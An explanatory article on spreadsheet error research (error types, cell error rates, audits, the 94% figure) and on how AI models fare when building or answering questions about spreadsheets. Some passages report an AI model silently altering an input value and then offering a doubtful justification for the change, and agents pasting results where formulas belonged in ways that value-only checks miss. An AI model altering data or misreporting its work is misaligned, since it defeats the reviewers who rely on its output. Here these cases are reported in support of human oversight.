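# Spreadsheet error audits and the oversight of AI inside spreadsheets

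## How spreadsheets calculate, how they go wrong, and where AI enters them

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding a number, text or a formula that calculates a result from other cells. People build spreadsheets in programs such as Microsoft Excel and Google Sheets to plan budgets, value companies, prepare tax returns and keep records. A spreadsheet with formulas is a computer program, but few of the people who build them have formal training in programming. Since the 1980s, a small research field has measured how often they make mistakes and how many of those mistakes reviewers find.

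Language models, the AI systems that produce text or code in reply to a written request, now work inside spreadsheet programs. They can fill in a cell, write a formula or build a whole workbook (a file of one or more sheets). Copilot, Microsoft's assistant in Excel, runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its help page, *What is Copilot in Excel?*, tells users to "review, edit, and verify anything Copilot creates" before they rely on it. How hard that is depends on what the model leaves in the workbook for a person to inspect.

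### A budget with ten formulas

Suppose a shop pays one assistant by the hour and wants to know what the next three months will cost. The owner types this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Hourly wage | 20 | | | | |
| **2** | Payroll tax rate | 10% | | | | |
| **3** | Month | Hours | Wages | Payroll tax | Rent | Total |
| **4** | January | 100 | `=B4*$B$1` | `=C4*$B$2` | 1,000 | `=C4+D4+E4` |
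| **5** | February | 120 | `=B5*$B$1` | `=C5*$B$2` | 1,000 | `=C5+D5+E5` |
| **6** | March | 110 | `=B6*$B$1` | `=C6*$B$2` | 1,000 | `=C6+D6+E6` |
| **7** | Quarter | | | | | `=SUM(F4:F6)` |

Letters name the columns and numbers name the rows, so B1 is the cell with the hourly wage. An entry that begins with an equals sign is a formula. The formula in C4 multiplies January's hours by the wage, and the cell displays the result, 2,000. Excel shows the formula in a bar above the grid only when someone selects the cell, and a printout shows the numbers without the formulas.

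The owner writes the wages formula once, in C4, and copies it down the column. Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel* explains that an ordinary reference is relative, which means it shifts with the formula, so B4 becomes B5 one row down. The reference to the wage in B1 has dollar signs, which make it absolute, so it stays the same in every row. Researchers often count a formula and all its copies as one root formula. This budget has ten formula cells and four root formulas.

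The formulas depend on one another. The wage determines the wages column, which determines the payroll tax. Both are included in the monthly totals, which F7 adds up to 10,260. If the owner changes the wage to 22, Excel updates all of these cells and F7 becomes 10,986. According to Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation*, the program keeps a tree of which cells depend on which, marks every cell that depends directly or indirectly on the changed one as "dirty", and recalculates the dirty cells in order. Formulas like these are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. The exceptions are a few functions such as NOW, which reads the clock, and RANDBETWEEN, which draws a random number.

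A mistake in one cell carries into the formulas that depend on it. Some mistakes are easy to see. When Excel cannot evaluate a formula, it displays an error value such as #DIV/0!, and every formula that refers to that cell then breaks too, as *MBABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on finance spreadsheets, points out. A plausible but wrong number spreads the same way, but nothing marks it as wrong.

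### Wrong now, or wrong later

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) sets out a classification from 1996 that much of the later research adopted. In this classification, an error is quantitative if it makes a final value wrong. Quantitative errors are divided into mechanical, logic and omission errors, all of which could occur in the shop's budget.

A mechanical error is a slip, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. If the owner rewrites the formula for March wages and accidentally clicks on February's hours, C6 becomes `=B5*$B$1` and the quarter's total is 10,480, which is 220 too much.

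A logic error is a formula that is wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong. This shop owes payroll tax on top of wages. An owner who believes the wages already include the tax might write `=C4-C4/(1+$B$2)` and copy it down. The quarter would then come to 10,200, which is 60 too low but doesn't look odd.

An omission error is a necessary item left out. Suppose the shop pays 600 for insurance every March, but the budget doesn't include it. The answer is wrong even though all ten formulas are right. Someone who checks the sheet cell by cell will not find the error, because it is not in any cell.

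Each of these is also a bottom-line error, an error in a final result that the user relies on. The number of errors depends on the counting method. The mistaken tax formula sits in three cells. Panko and Halverson would count it once, in the cell where it arose, which gives one error among the 18 cells that hold numbers or formulas, or about 6%. Counting every wrong tax cell against formula cells alone gives three in ten, and counting root formulas gives one in four. Any of these could be reported as the sheet's "cell error rate", so the figure means little unless the reader knows what it was divided by.

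The types of error matter because people catch some more reliably than others. Panko and Halverson borrowed their scheme from Allwood, who in 1984 watched students solve mathematical problems. The students noticed and fixed 83% of their calculation slips but noticed none of the steps they had skipped. Spreadsheet errors seem to follow a similar pattern. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), mechanical, logic and omission errors occur at different rates and, in one limited test, reviewers also detected them at different rates.

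The most common type of error depends on the task. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports one experiment in which 45% of errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical. In another, 53% were omissions and only 3% were mechanical. Panko attributes the high share of omissions to a passage in the instructions that gave the crew size, number of days and hours per day close together, so participants often left one out.

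Logic errors can also persist after someone points them out. Panko and Halverson observed that when one member of a group pointed out certain errors, the others often ignored the warning. They named these Cassandra errors, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. Groups were good at removing errors that are obvious once mentioned, but very poor at removing Cassandra errors. The mistaken tax formula could well be a Cassandra error, since its author has a reason for it.

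A qualitative error leaves the current result correct but makes a later one likely to be wrong. According to Panko, the most common is typing a number into a formula instead of a cell reference. If the formula for February's wages is `=B5*20`, the budget still comes to 10,260. But when the wage rises to 22 and the owner updates B1, February stays at the old rate and the total is 264 too low. Panko cites an experiment by Teo and Tan in which students who built their spreadsheets this way made more errors when they later changed the assumptions.

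It is not always clear when a typed number is an error. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, point out that a growth formula may contain "1 + growth rate" and that few people would call the 1 an error. In their own audits they found many borderline cells on which careful researchers could disagree. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, accepts a typed number in a cell marked as an input but counts it as an error in a formula or a calculation cell, where nobody can trace it to an input or update it by changing one.

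### What each kind of study can measure

In a field audit, someone, usually an outsider, checks spreadsheets that an organisation uses. This is the most direct way to study errors in working spreadsheets. But the auditor has no list of the true errors to check against, so an audit counts only the errors the auditor found, and that number depends on effort. Powell and colleagues review one audit in which a single auditor spent an average of two hours on each spreadsheet, and another, at the company NYNEX, in which a three-person team checked each of the six main modules of one large spreadsheet. Many audit reports don't define what counts as an error.

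An auditor also sees only the cell, not how it was made. If C6 multiplies February's hours by the wage, the owner may have clicked on the wrong cell, or may pay wages a month in arrears, in which case C5 is the odd formula.

A development experiment gives participants a written problem and asks them to build the spreadsheet. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count all the errors. They can also watch errors happen. In an early study, Brown and Gould videotaped participants and recorded every keystroke. But experiments cannot directly measure the error rate of spreadsheets used at work. One person builds a laboratory spreadsheet in a short time, and hardly anyone uses it afterwards. Working spreadsheets are often large, and several people may build and revise them over months. Panko cites a collection of 9,120 workbooks from the energy company Enron that held more than 20 million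 formula cells, an average of over 2,000 per workbook. Because of these differences, Powell and colleagues urge great caution in applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets. Panko is more confident, because the few audits that reported cell error rates found rates similar to those in the experiments.

In a seeded-error experiment, researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet and ask people to find them. Because they know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the detection rate (the share of errors that a reviewer finds), which isn't possible in an ordinary audit. The experiment can't show how many errors people make, because the researchers chose the number. They also chose the kinds of errors, and reviewers would score better on a sheet full of typing slips than on one full of omissions. Powell and colleagues add that most participants in these studies had not been taught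 how to look for errors, so the results may not hold for reviewers who have.

### Where a language model can sit

All of this research assumed that a person had typed what was in the cells. A language model can now do that work in several ways, which leave very different things in the spreadsheet.

Say the shop also keeps a list of 300 receipts, and the owner wants to label each one as stock, repairs or office costs. This can be done with an AI function, a worksheet function that sends a prompt to a language model and puts the reply in the cell. Google is testing one in Sheets, and Excel had one called COPILOT, which Microsoft described as non-deterministic and retired in September 2026. A person checking the labels can read the prompt, the receipt and the answer, but there are no steps in between to read. A correct label on one receipt does not guarantee a correct label on the next, so all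 300 need checking.

After an AI model writes a formula into a cell, Excel calculates the results deterministically, without further involvement from the model. A reviewer who reads one root formula has therefore checked the reasoning in every row that holds a copy, though the inputs still need checking. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of reported spreadsheet failures, observes that a correct AI-written formula "may be right everywhere it is reused".

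Users can also inspect wrong formulas. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent, an AI system that reads and edits a workbook over several steps, which wrote formulas from general financial knowledge without checking where the figures were in the workbook. It sensibly defined book value per share as total equity divided by shares outstanding, but its formulas used the wrong rows. Only about 4% of the cells were right. The agent made the same kind of mistake as the shop owner who clicked the wrong cell, but on a large scale, and anyone could have seen it by selecting one of those cells and following its references.

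A formula can be visible and still be hard to read. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) asked Anthropic's add-in for a sensitivity analysis, a table showing how the result changes with the inputs. The add-in had no access to Excel's own tool for this, so Claude condensed the whole model into a single cell and copied that cell down the sheet. The numbers were accurate in every test, but a reviewer must also check this compressed version of the model, and the table breaks if someone changes the model's logic. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* raises a related worry, that hidden structure is harder to inspect when the person in charge generated the formulas and never had to understand them.

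An AI model can also leave a hard-coded value, a number typed or pasted where a formula should calculate it. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, asked an extension of ChatGPT for a spreadsheet model of a month's spending on apples. The daily costs it returned were correct (four apples at 0.79 came to 3.16), but they were numbers rather than formulas, so they would not have updated if the price changed. The extension ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. In spring 2026, Grossman and Hsu got working formulas from Claude for all five of their problems.

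Even so, Claude altered one of about a hundred data values in a teaching case about a power company. The change affected only the sixth significant digit of the final answer, too little to matter to a business, but no one could have found it by checking the workbook's formulas. To catch an altered input, a person has to compare it with the source document. Grossman and Hsu could also compare the result with a correct model of the case, which an ordinary user would not have.

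Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes a chat mode that analyses a workbook and replies in a side pane without changing the grid. If the owner asks what the quarter will cost at a wage of 22 and reads "10,986", the only way to test that answer is to do the calculation again. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) argued that such a pane is no replacement for a worksheet function, because a person has to read the answer, judge it and paste it in by hand. Once pasted, the answer is one more hard-coded value. Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable check either. When Grossman and Hsu asked Claude about the altered input, it replied that the change made the optimisation more numerically stable. Grossman, who has expertise in optimisation, did not believe it, but thought that someone without that background might have accepted the explanation.

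Grossman and colleagues use the term "problem of confidence" for the general difficulty of deciding what to do with a spreadsheet received from another person or a machine. In decades of measurements on spreadsheets built by people, reviewers missed many of the errors in formulas they could open and read. AI output may have no formula behind it, which raises the question of how people will catch its errors.

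## How often spreadsheet cells are wrong

The cell error rate is the share of number and formula cells that are wrong. Most published rates fall between 1% and 5%. Someone who gets 98 out of 100 formulas right is working carefully, but a final result usually depends on many cells, and one wrong cell can make it wrong.

The error rate also depends on what researchers count and what they divide by, as the example of the shop's mistaken tax formula showed. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) count an error only in the cell where it arose, a method they call "original sin" and describe as almost universal. For example, they counted a mistake that appeared in both years of a two-year forecast as one error. Other researchers count every cell that holds a copy of the mistake, which can make the total ten times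 larger.

### From one cell to the final result

Suppose that each cell has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and that the final result depends on *n* cells. One cell is right with probability 1 − *e*. If a mistake in one cell makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, two cells are both right with probability (1 − *e*)², and all *n* are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. In every other case the result is wrong, so the chance of a bottom-line error is

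E = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the cell error rate *e* is 2% and a result depends on 25 cells, the chance that all of them are right is (0.98)²⁵, or about 0.60, so the result is wrong about 40% of the time. With 100 cells, it is wrong 87% of the time.

| Cell error rate | 10 cells | 25 cells | 100 cells | 500 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |
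| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Few people guess these numbers. According to *Thinking is Bad*, many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong put the chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet at 15% or 20%. With only ten formulas it is already 40%. (The paper misprints the formula itself, leaving out both subtractions, though its table of results is right.)

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors in copied formulas are not. In the shop's budget from the previous section, the quarter's total depends on ten formula cells, but the owner wrote only four formulas and copied the rest. If each formula has a 2% chance of being wrong, ten formulas give an 18% chance of a wrong total and four give 8%. The lower figure is more accurate if the owner copied correctly, because the three wages formulas are then right or wrong together. *Thinking is Bad* therefore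 uses the number of root formulas, those written rather than copied, for *n*. Copying can also introduce errors, for instance when someone forgets the dollar signs and a reference shifts, so the best value for *n* is probably somewhat higher than the number of root formulas.

Working spreadsheets have far more formula cells than unique formulas. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined 50 workbooks with a median of 1,294 formula cells. A typical workbook had only 105 or 193 unique formulas, depending on which of two programs counted them. Each mistake covered ten cells on average.

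Errors also cluster in particular workbooks. Of the 4,855 wrong cells the team found, 1,711 were in a single file. Because of this clustering, more of the other files are free of errors than one would expect from the average error rate.

The formula also assumes that every error reaches the final result, and many do not. In a second audit, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) corrected 117 confirmed errors and found that 47 of the corrections changed no values. Often a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell held the same value as the right one. Many workbooks also calculated hundreds or thousands of results that fed into nothing else, rather than the few key outputs the team had expected. In such a workbook, *n* must be calculated separately for each result, and it may be small.

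The formula gives a fair idea of how quickly small error rates add up, but it tends to overstate the risk when the user includes every formula cell and treats every error as important.

### What people get wrong when they build a spreadsheet

Development experiments give the cleanest estimates of *e*. Panko collected 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks. The average cell error rate was 3.9%.

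The studies behind that average differ a good deal. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists the early ones. Brown and Gould asked nine experienced spreadsheet developers to build three spreadsheets each, and 63% of the 27 results had errors. In an experiment by Panko and Halverson, 42 undergraduates working alone made errors in 5.6% of cells, and 79% of their spreadsheets were wrong. Panko and Sprague used a much easier problem, about crews building two walls, which required almost no specialist knowledge. The cell error rate was 2.2% for undergraduates, 2.1% for MBA students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets, and 1.1% for MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience.

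Panko reports that the differences between these three groups were not statistically significant and concludes that experienced people make errors too. That is clearly true, since 24% of the experienced group's spreadsheets were wrong. But that group had only 17 people, and an experiment that small could easily miss a real halving of the error rate.

The wall problem also provides a rough check on the compounding formula. Panko gives 25 to 50 cells as the usual size of a spreadsheet in these experiments. For 25 cells, the formula predicts that a cell error rate of 1.1% will make 24% of spreadsheets wrong, which matches the experienced students' result. At a rate of 2.2%, it predicts 43%, but only 35% of the undergraduates' spreadsheets were wrong. That prediction is a little high, as one would expect if some people made several errors and others made none.

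Some experiments report much higher rates, usually because they measured something else. Olson and Nilsen found errors in 21% of formula cells, but they counted mistakes before participants could correct them. Janvrin and Morrison's figures of 7% to 17% cover only the cells that link one worksheet to another. *Kale* (2026), which describes a spreadsheet system meant to make changes to a sheet safer, tested people on edits chosen for their risk. For four of the five kinds of risk, participants using Google Sheets introduced the expected error in 30% to 83% of cases. The paper compares these figures with Panko's 3.9%, but edits chosen because they often go wrong don't represent typical cells. The comparison does show that, because most cells are easy, a low average can hide a few kinds of work that go wrong more often than not.

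The 3.9% therefore depends on which problems the researchers chose. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko acknowledges that the experiments used only a few tasks. Panko singles out the wall problem, on which people make very few errors, and asks for new tasks and non-student participants.

A better reason to trust the general range comes from outside spreadsheets. Panko sets the experiments beside four large collections of inspections of computer programs, where the unit is a line of code:

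| Source | Errors |
|---|---|
| Weller, more than 6,000 inspections in industry | 1.9% of lines |
| O'Neill, National Software Quality Experiment | 2.0% of lines |
| Cohen, 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems | 3.2% of lines |
| Graden and Horsley, 2.5 million lines at AT&T | 3.7% of lines |
| 14 spreadsheet experiments, 967 people | 3.9% of cells |

Professional programmers wrote that code for their employers, so the spreadsheet figure can't be dismissed as the work of careless students. A line of code is not the same unit as a spreadsheet cell, but Panko argues that people make errors at similar rates in tasks of similar mental difficulty, typically 1% to 5% for tasks like calculating, writing and programming. The argument is reasonably persuasive, but that range is wide. For a result that depends on 25 cells, the chance of error is 22% at the low end and 72% at the high end.

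### What auditors found in working spreadsheets

Most of the well-known field audits date from 1987 to 2004. Davies and Ikin, and later Cragg and King, each looked at a small sample of spreadsheets from ten organisations. Butler audited spreadsheets for HM Customs and Excise, then a British tax authority. Hicks led a team inspection at the company NYNEX, and Lukasik and Clermont each examined a handful of large files. Coopers and Lybrand and KPMG checked spreadsheets as a commercial service, as did Mercer, where Lawrence and Lee worked on the reviews. The table combines Panko's accounts of these audits with those in the literature review by Powell and colleagues.

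| Audit | Spreadsheets | Method | What counted | Share with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | No details given | Serious errors | 21% | – |
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | Tax audit | Errors that raised the tax due | 11% | – |
| Cragg and King, 1993 | 20 | One person, about 2 hours each | No threshold reported | 25% | – |
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | Three-person code inspection | No threshold reported | 100% | 1.2% of cells |
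| Coopers and Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Commercial audit | Results off by at least 5% | 91% | – |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | Commercial audit | "Major" errors | 91% | – |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | Rebuilt in a financial modelling language | No threshold reported | 100% | 2.2% and 2.5% of cells |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | Tax audit with special software | Errors that raised the tax due | 86% | 0.4% of formula cells |
| Clermont and colleagues, 2002 | 3 | Special software, then the developer's agreement | Irregularities the developer accepted as errors | 100% | 3.0% of cells |
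| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | Commercial review of first versions | Issues raised with the developer | 100% | 6.9% of unique formulas |

The share of spreadsheets with errors jumps in the middle of the table. Panko put it at 24% for all 367 spreadsheets in a list compiled in 2000, but at 91% for the 54 audited from 1997 onwards. Panko's explanation is that most older audits used methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors.

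The difference in effort was large. Cragg and King's auditor spent about two hours on each file. Aurigemma and Panko cite PricewaterhouseCoopers audits in Amsterdam that took 25 to 75 hours for a spreadsheet of moderate size, and a description of City of London practice that puts the range at 25 to several hundred hours.

The share of spreadsheets reported to have errors can depend heavily on how likely the auditor is to notice each error. If every spreadsheet in a sample has three errors, a hurried auditor with a 10% chance of noticing each error will report errors in about 27% of the spreadsheets. An auditor with a 60% chance will report errors in about 94%.

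The percentage also depends on what counts as an error. Davies and Ikin's 21% covers the four of their 19 spreadsheets that had major errors. Only five had no errors or bad practices, so the broadest definition would give 74%. Coopers and Lybrand ignored errors that changed a result by less than 5% and still found errors in 91% of files. That stricter threshold should have lowered their figure, so it can't explain the rise.

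The choice of spreadsheets might explain part of it. Clients pay for audits of large or important models, and large models have more places for errors. Butler's two audits are the hardest to interpret. The first found errors in 11% of 273 files, and the second in six out of seven. Panko counts the second among the audits with better methods, but Powell and colleagues say Butler used the same procedure both times. The agency's published procedure let auditors stop early if errors seemed unlikely or unimportant, and reserved detailed inspection for a small group of riskier files. If the seven came from that group, they would have had more errors than ordinary tax returns whatever the method.

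The cell error rates are more consistent than the shares. Hicks and Lukasik, who probably caught most of the errors, found rates between 1.2% and 2.5%, somewhat below the experimental average but in the same range. Aurigemma and Panko conclude that organisations remove few errors after a spreadsheet is built. In commercial software, by contrast, testing before release reduces the error rate from 2–5% of lines to about 0.1% or 0.2%.

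Clermont's 3.0% comes from 1,832 error cells that the auditors found among 60,446. Only 241 of those, or 0.4% of all cells, were quantitative errors. The rest were practices that might cause trouble later.

### Where the 94% comes from

The best-known figure in the field, that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors, is Panko's average of the audits from 1995 onwards. The version that Powell and colleagues examined covered seven studies and 88 spreadsheets, with an average cell error rate of 5.2%. Panko later gave the same percentage for 85 spreadsheets, excluding Clermont's three.

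Powell and colleagues objected that three of the seven sources were unpublished and that most gave little or no information about their definition of an error or their method of finding one. They objected most specifically to Lawrence and Lee's figure of 6.9%. It came from first versions of 30 project-finance models, which the developers later revised six times on average, and it was the share of formulas about which the auditors had raised an "issue". Lawrence and Lee did not define the term, and some issues may have been only questions.

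This objection weakens the 5.2% average cell error rate much more than the 94% share of spreadsheets with errors. Lawrence and Lee supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the 5.2% average. Without those 30, the weighted average drops to about 1.4%. The share of spreadsheets with errors falls only from 94% to 91%, because nearly all the other files had errors too.

A more serious problem is that people take the 94% to describe all spreadsheets. It comes from fewer than a hundred files, mostly large models that somebody had a reason to audit, and these cannot represent spreadsheets in general, many of which are small lists with hardly any formulas. A fair summary is that skilled people who have spent days checking a large business spreadsheet have nearly always found something wrong, though not necessarily anything that mattered.

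Later counts gave a slightly lower share. Aurigemma and Panko (2014), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, reported nine studies since 1995 that found errors in 84% of 163 spreadsheets. Seven earlier studies and the two audits by Powell's team would add up to exactly 163 files. The share was higher, at 91%, in the studies that reported only serious errors. Counting only serious errors can't increase the number of errors in a given file, so those studies must have used worse spreadsheets or better auditors.

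Later publications have kept repeating the 94% figure. In August 2024 the science news site Phys.org published *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The study, by Poon and colleagues, was a literature review rather than a new audit, and according to ZME Science it covered 35.5 years of articles. The original figure also included errors that were not critical. In November 2025 SecurityBrief UK (2025) repeated the 94%, this time for "business-critical spreadsheets". Tech Newsday's *90% of spreadsheets have at least one major error* (2024) attributed its number to a recent study of spreadsheets with more than 150 rows, but the number is very close to what Coopers and Lybrand reported in 1997. Research papers also still rely on older work. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus*, from September 2026, gives an error rate of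 roughly 1% to 5% of calculating cells and cites Panko and Powell's team from 2008.

### A larger audit, and a dispute about it

Powell's team wanted an audit with a published method and a stated definition of error. For *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, they collected 50 finished spreadsheets from the web and from organisations such as consulting companies, a bank and a state agency. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training. They ran two checking programs on each workbook, followed up what the programs flagged, and then read the remaining formulas. This took an average of 3.25 hours per file.

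They found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, again 94%. The wrong cells made up 1.79% of 270,722 formula cells. The largest category was hard-coding, meaning numbers typed inside formulas, with 2,111 of the 4,855 error cells. Without it, the rate is 1.0%. The team's next paper gives a range of 0.8% to 1.8%, depending on the definition of an error. Panko classes hard-coding as a qualitative error, and the experiments counted only wrong results, so the lower end of that range is the better match for them.

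Aurigemma and Panko (2010) replied that the audit had probably missed many errors. The auditors received each spreadsheet with no explanation from the person who built it, which makes faulty reasoning hard to recognise. Nobody had measured what share of errors the method caught, for example by having several people inspect the same file independently. The auditors had also worked too fast. In software inspection, reviewers start to miss many more errors when they cover more than 100 to 200 lines an hour.

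The complaint about speed is weaker for a typical workbook than for the largest ones. Checking a typical workbook's 105 to 193 unique formulas in 3.25 hours means a rate of 30 to 60 formulas an hour, well within the limit. One of the largest workbooks had 1,685 unique formulas by one program's count, and another program's highest count was 4,081, but no audit took longer than 15.3 hours.

The other two criticisms are harder to answer. The team wrote that there was no guarantee of finding every error, and that they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong without access to the developers. Their categories also left gaps. Panko pointed out that an "omission" in this audit meant a formula that referred to a blank cell, not something missing from the model, which had been a common error in Panko's experiments. The audit also recorded only ten cells with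 bad data, although the median workbook had 562 typed numbers. In the second paper, the team explains that most of the data was undocumented and that they had no practical way to check it. The 1.0% is therefore a rate for visibly wrong formulas, and the share of all wrong cells could be higher or lower.

The second audit, by Powell and colleagues, covered 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and dealt with some of these objections. The developers described their spreadsheets beforehand, two researchers checked each one independently, and the developers then responded to every point in interviews. The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 were confirmed as errors. (One sentence of the paper and a later response give the total as 177, but only 117 agrees with the paper's other numbers.) Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no confirmed errors.

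That leaves 64% with errors, far below 94%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second audit ignored most hard-coding and the developers volunteered spreadsheets that they understood well. The developers also had a say in what counted as an error, and people do defend their own mistakes. Still, most of the issues were dropped after a conversation with the developer, which is a good reason to be careful with any audit that counts issues, as Lawrence and Lee's did.

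Five of the nine clean spreadsheets came from one small consulting company, whose work the team admired for its design and documentation. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) called this result anomalous. It argued that nobody produces a large error-free spreadsheet by chance, so the company must have tested its work repeatedly, cell by cell, or used a method unknown to researchers.

The compounding formula shows why the result looked suspicious. If each of the five had 100 root formulas and the usual error rate was 2%, the chance of finding no errors in any of them would be about one in 24,000. At the 0.4% rate that Butler found in tax spreadsheets, it would be 13%. So the auditors may have missed something, or the company's error rate may have been much lower than average. Powell's team saw large differences in quality between organisations and even within one of them, which makes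 the second explanation plausible and a single cell error rate for all spreadsheets unlikely.

About 1% of formula cells in finished business workbooks are wrong, as a reasonable low estimate, since trained students found that many errors in a few hours without asking anyone for help. People building a small model from a written description typically get 2% to 5% of cells wrong.

### How large working spreadsheets are

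Whether such rates matter depends on the size of the spreadsheet, and the evidence on size is much better. The Enron workbooks average more than 2,000 formula cells each, which is not unusual. Panko cites McDaid and colleagues, who found 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of two organisations, with an average of over 4,000 formulas each. These figures are counts of formulas, not audits, so they give a value for *n* but not for *e*.

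Most of those formulas will be copies. In the 50 workbooks that Powell's team audited, the median share of unique formulas was 10% by one program's count and 25% by the other's. A spreadsheet with 4,000 formulas would have 400 unique ones at the lower figure. A result that depends on all 400 has at least an even chance of being right only if the error rate is below about 0.17%, or one in 580. The lowest rate in the table of field audits, Butler's 0.4%, is more than twice that.

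## How often AI-made spreadsheet work is wrong

Nobody seems to have published a cell error rate for AI-made spreadsheets to compare with the 1% to 5% that researchers have found for people. Tests of AI models usually grade each task as a whole, so the formula, workbook or answer a model produces either passes or fails. Even the best models fail most of the harder tests, but a task can be failed because of one wrong cell in a thousand or, in some tests, poor formatting.

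### Single formulas

Tests that ask for one formula at a time come closest to the human measurements. In *Formula SPIN*, Xie (2026) trained a small language model to write formulas, using a collection of 70,799 questions about tables, each with a correct formula. On questions held back from training, the model's formulas, when run, gave the right result 87.1% of the time, so about 13% were wrong.

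By the compounding formula from the previous section, a result that depends on ten formulas, each with a 13% error rate, would be wrong three times out of four. We probably can't infer much from this about the leading models of late 2026, because Xie started from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the strongest general models in the comparison were from 2025. People in most of the spreadsheet experiments could look at their results and fix them, so the closest human figure is the 21% that Olson and Nilsen counted before corrections.

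Newer models do better on short tasks. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *SpreadsheetBench*, collected 912 questions from online Excel forums and tried each solution on about three spreadsheets, so an answer that worked on one by luck would probably fail on another. In *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (July 2026), Sigurðarson reported that an agent scored 91.25% on a checked set of 400 of these questions, failing 35. The agent combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with formula-calculating software from the company GRID.

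### Whole workbooks

Building a workbook from scratch is much harder. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes MBABench-2.0, a test with 101 tasks such as valuing a company or planning the repayment of a loan. The agent gets a workbook with inputs, instructions and questions, and has to build a financial model that answers the questions. The team tested eight AI models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each in up to four programs.

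The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. A workbook that failed could still have the right numbers, because it also had to meet all but a few of more than a hundred other criteria, including labelled units and right-aligned numbers. One task asked for a company's daily accounts over ten years and had 130 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model to answer them all, but it still failed, partly because its dates and ten-year span were hard to change, which Panko would call a qualitative error.

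Measured by numerical accuracy, the top agents solved most of the easy tasks, but the best agent solved only 59% of those rated medium or harder and 45% of the hard ones. An agent failed a task if even one answer was wrong, missing or hard-coded.

Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% of the inaccurate attempts to misread instructions. In one task, agents paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month because the instructions set a bi-weekly schedule. In another, they used simple interest where the instructions asked for the Canadian compound method. In the daily-accounts task, seven agents gave the balance of the company's share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for its cash-flow movement, 26.4 million.

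When seven agents misread a question in the same way, the wording may be part of the cause. The team had revised the instructions to remove ambiguities, but the agents still couldn't ask anyone what the question meant, as an employee could have asked the boss.

A spreadsheet can have correct numbers and still contain faults. In one task from the earlier *MBABench*, from May 2026, a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in where formulas belonged. In another task, the same agent summed a range of quarters that was one place off, but got the expected answer because the quarterly figures were so similar. A test that only compared final values would have passed both workbooks. The researchers found the faults because they also had a second language model grade the formulas.

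### Answers about a workbook

Models can also answer questions about a workbook without editing it. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested this in *GDP.xlsx* with 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with a complete workbook or data file. They graded only the text of each answer, using 791 criteria, about 11 per request. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion for its request. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, 38.3%, and the median across the 20 model configurations was 19.3%.

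One task was to make a table of tenancies with "discounts ending or actionable breaks", where a break is a right to end the lease early. The model Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine tenancies that qualified, all correctly. The three it missed qualified only through a break, and the breaks were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them. Someone who checked the table lease by lease would have found no errors. They would have had to search the workbook again to notice the missing three.

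The professionals who wrote the requests each started from work that leading models had already failed to do for them. The 38.3% is therefore a success rate on tasks chosen for their difficulty, and the rate on ordinary office questions is likely to be higher.

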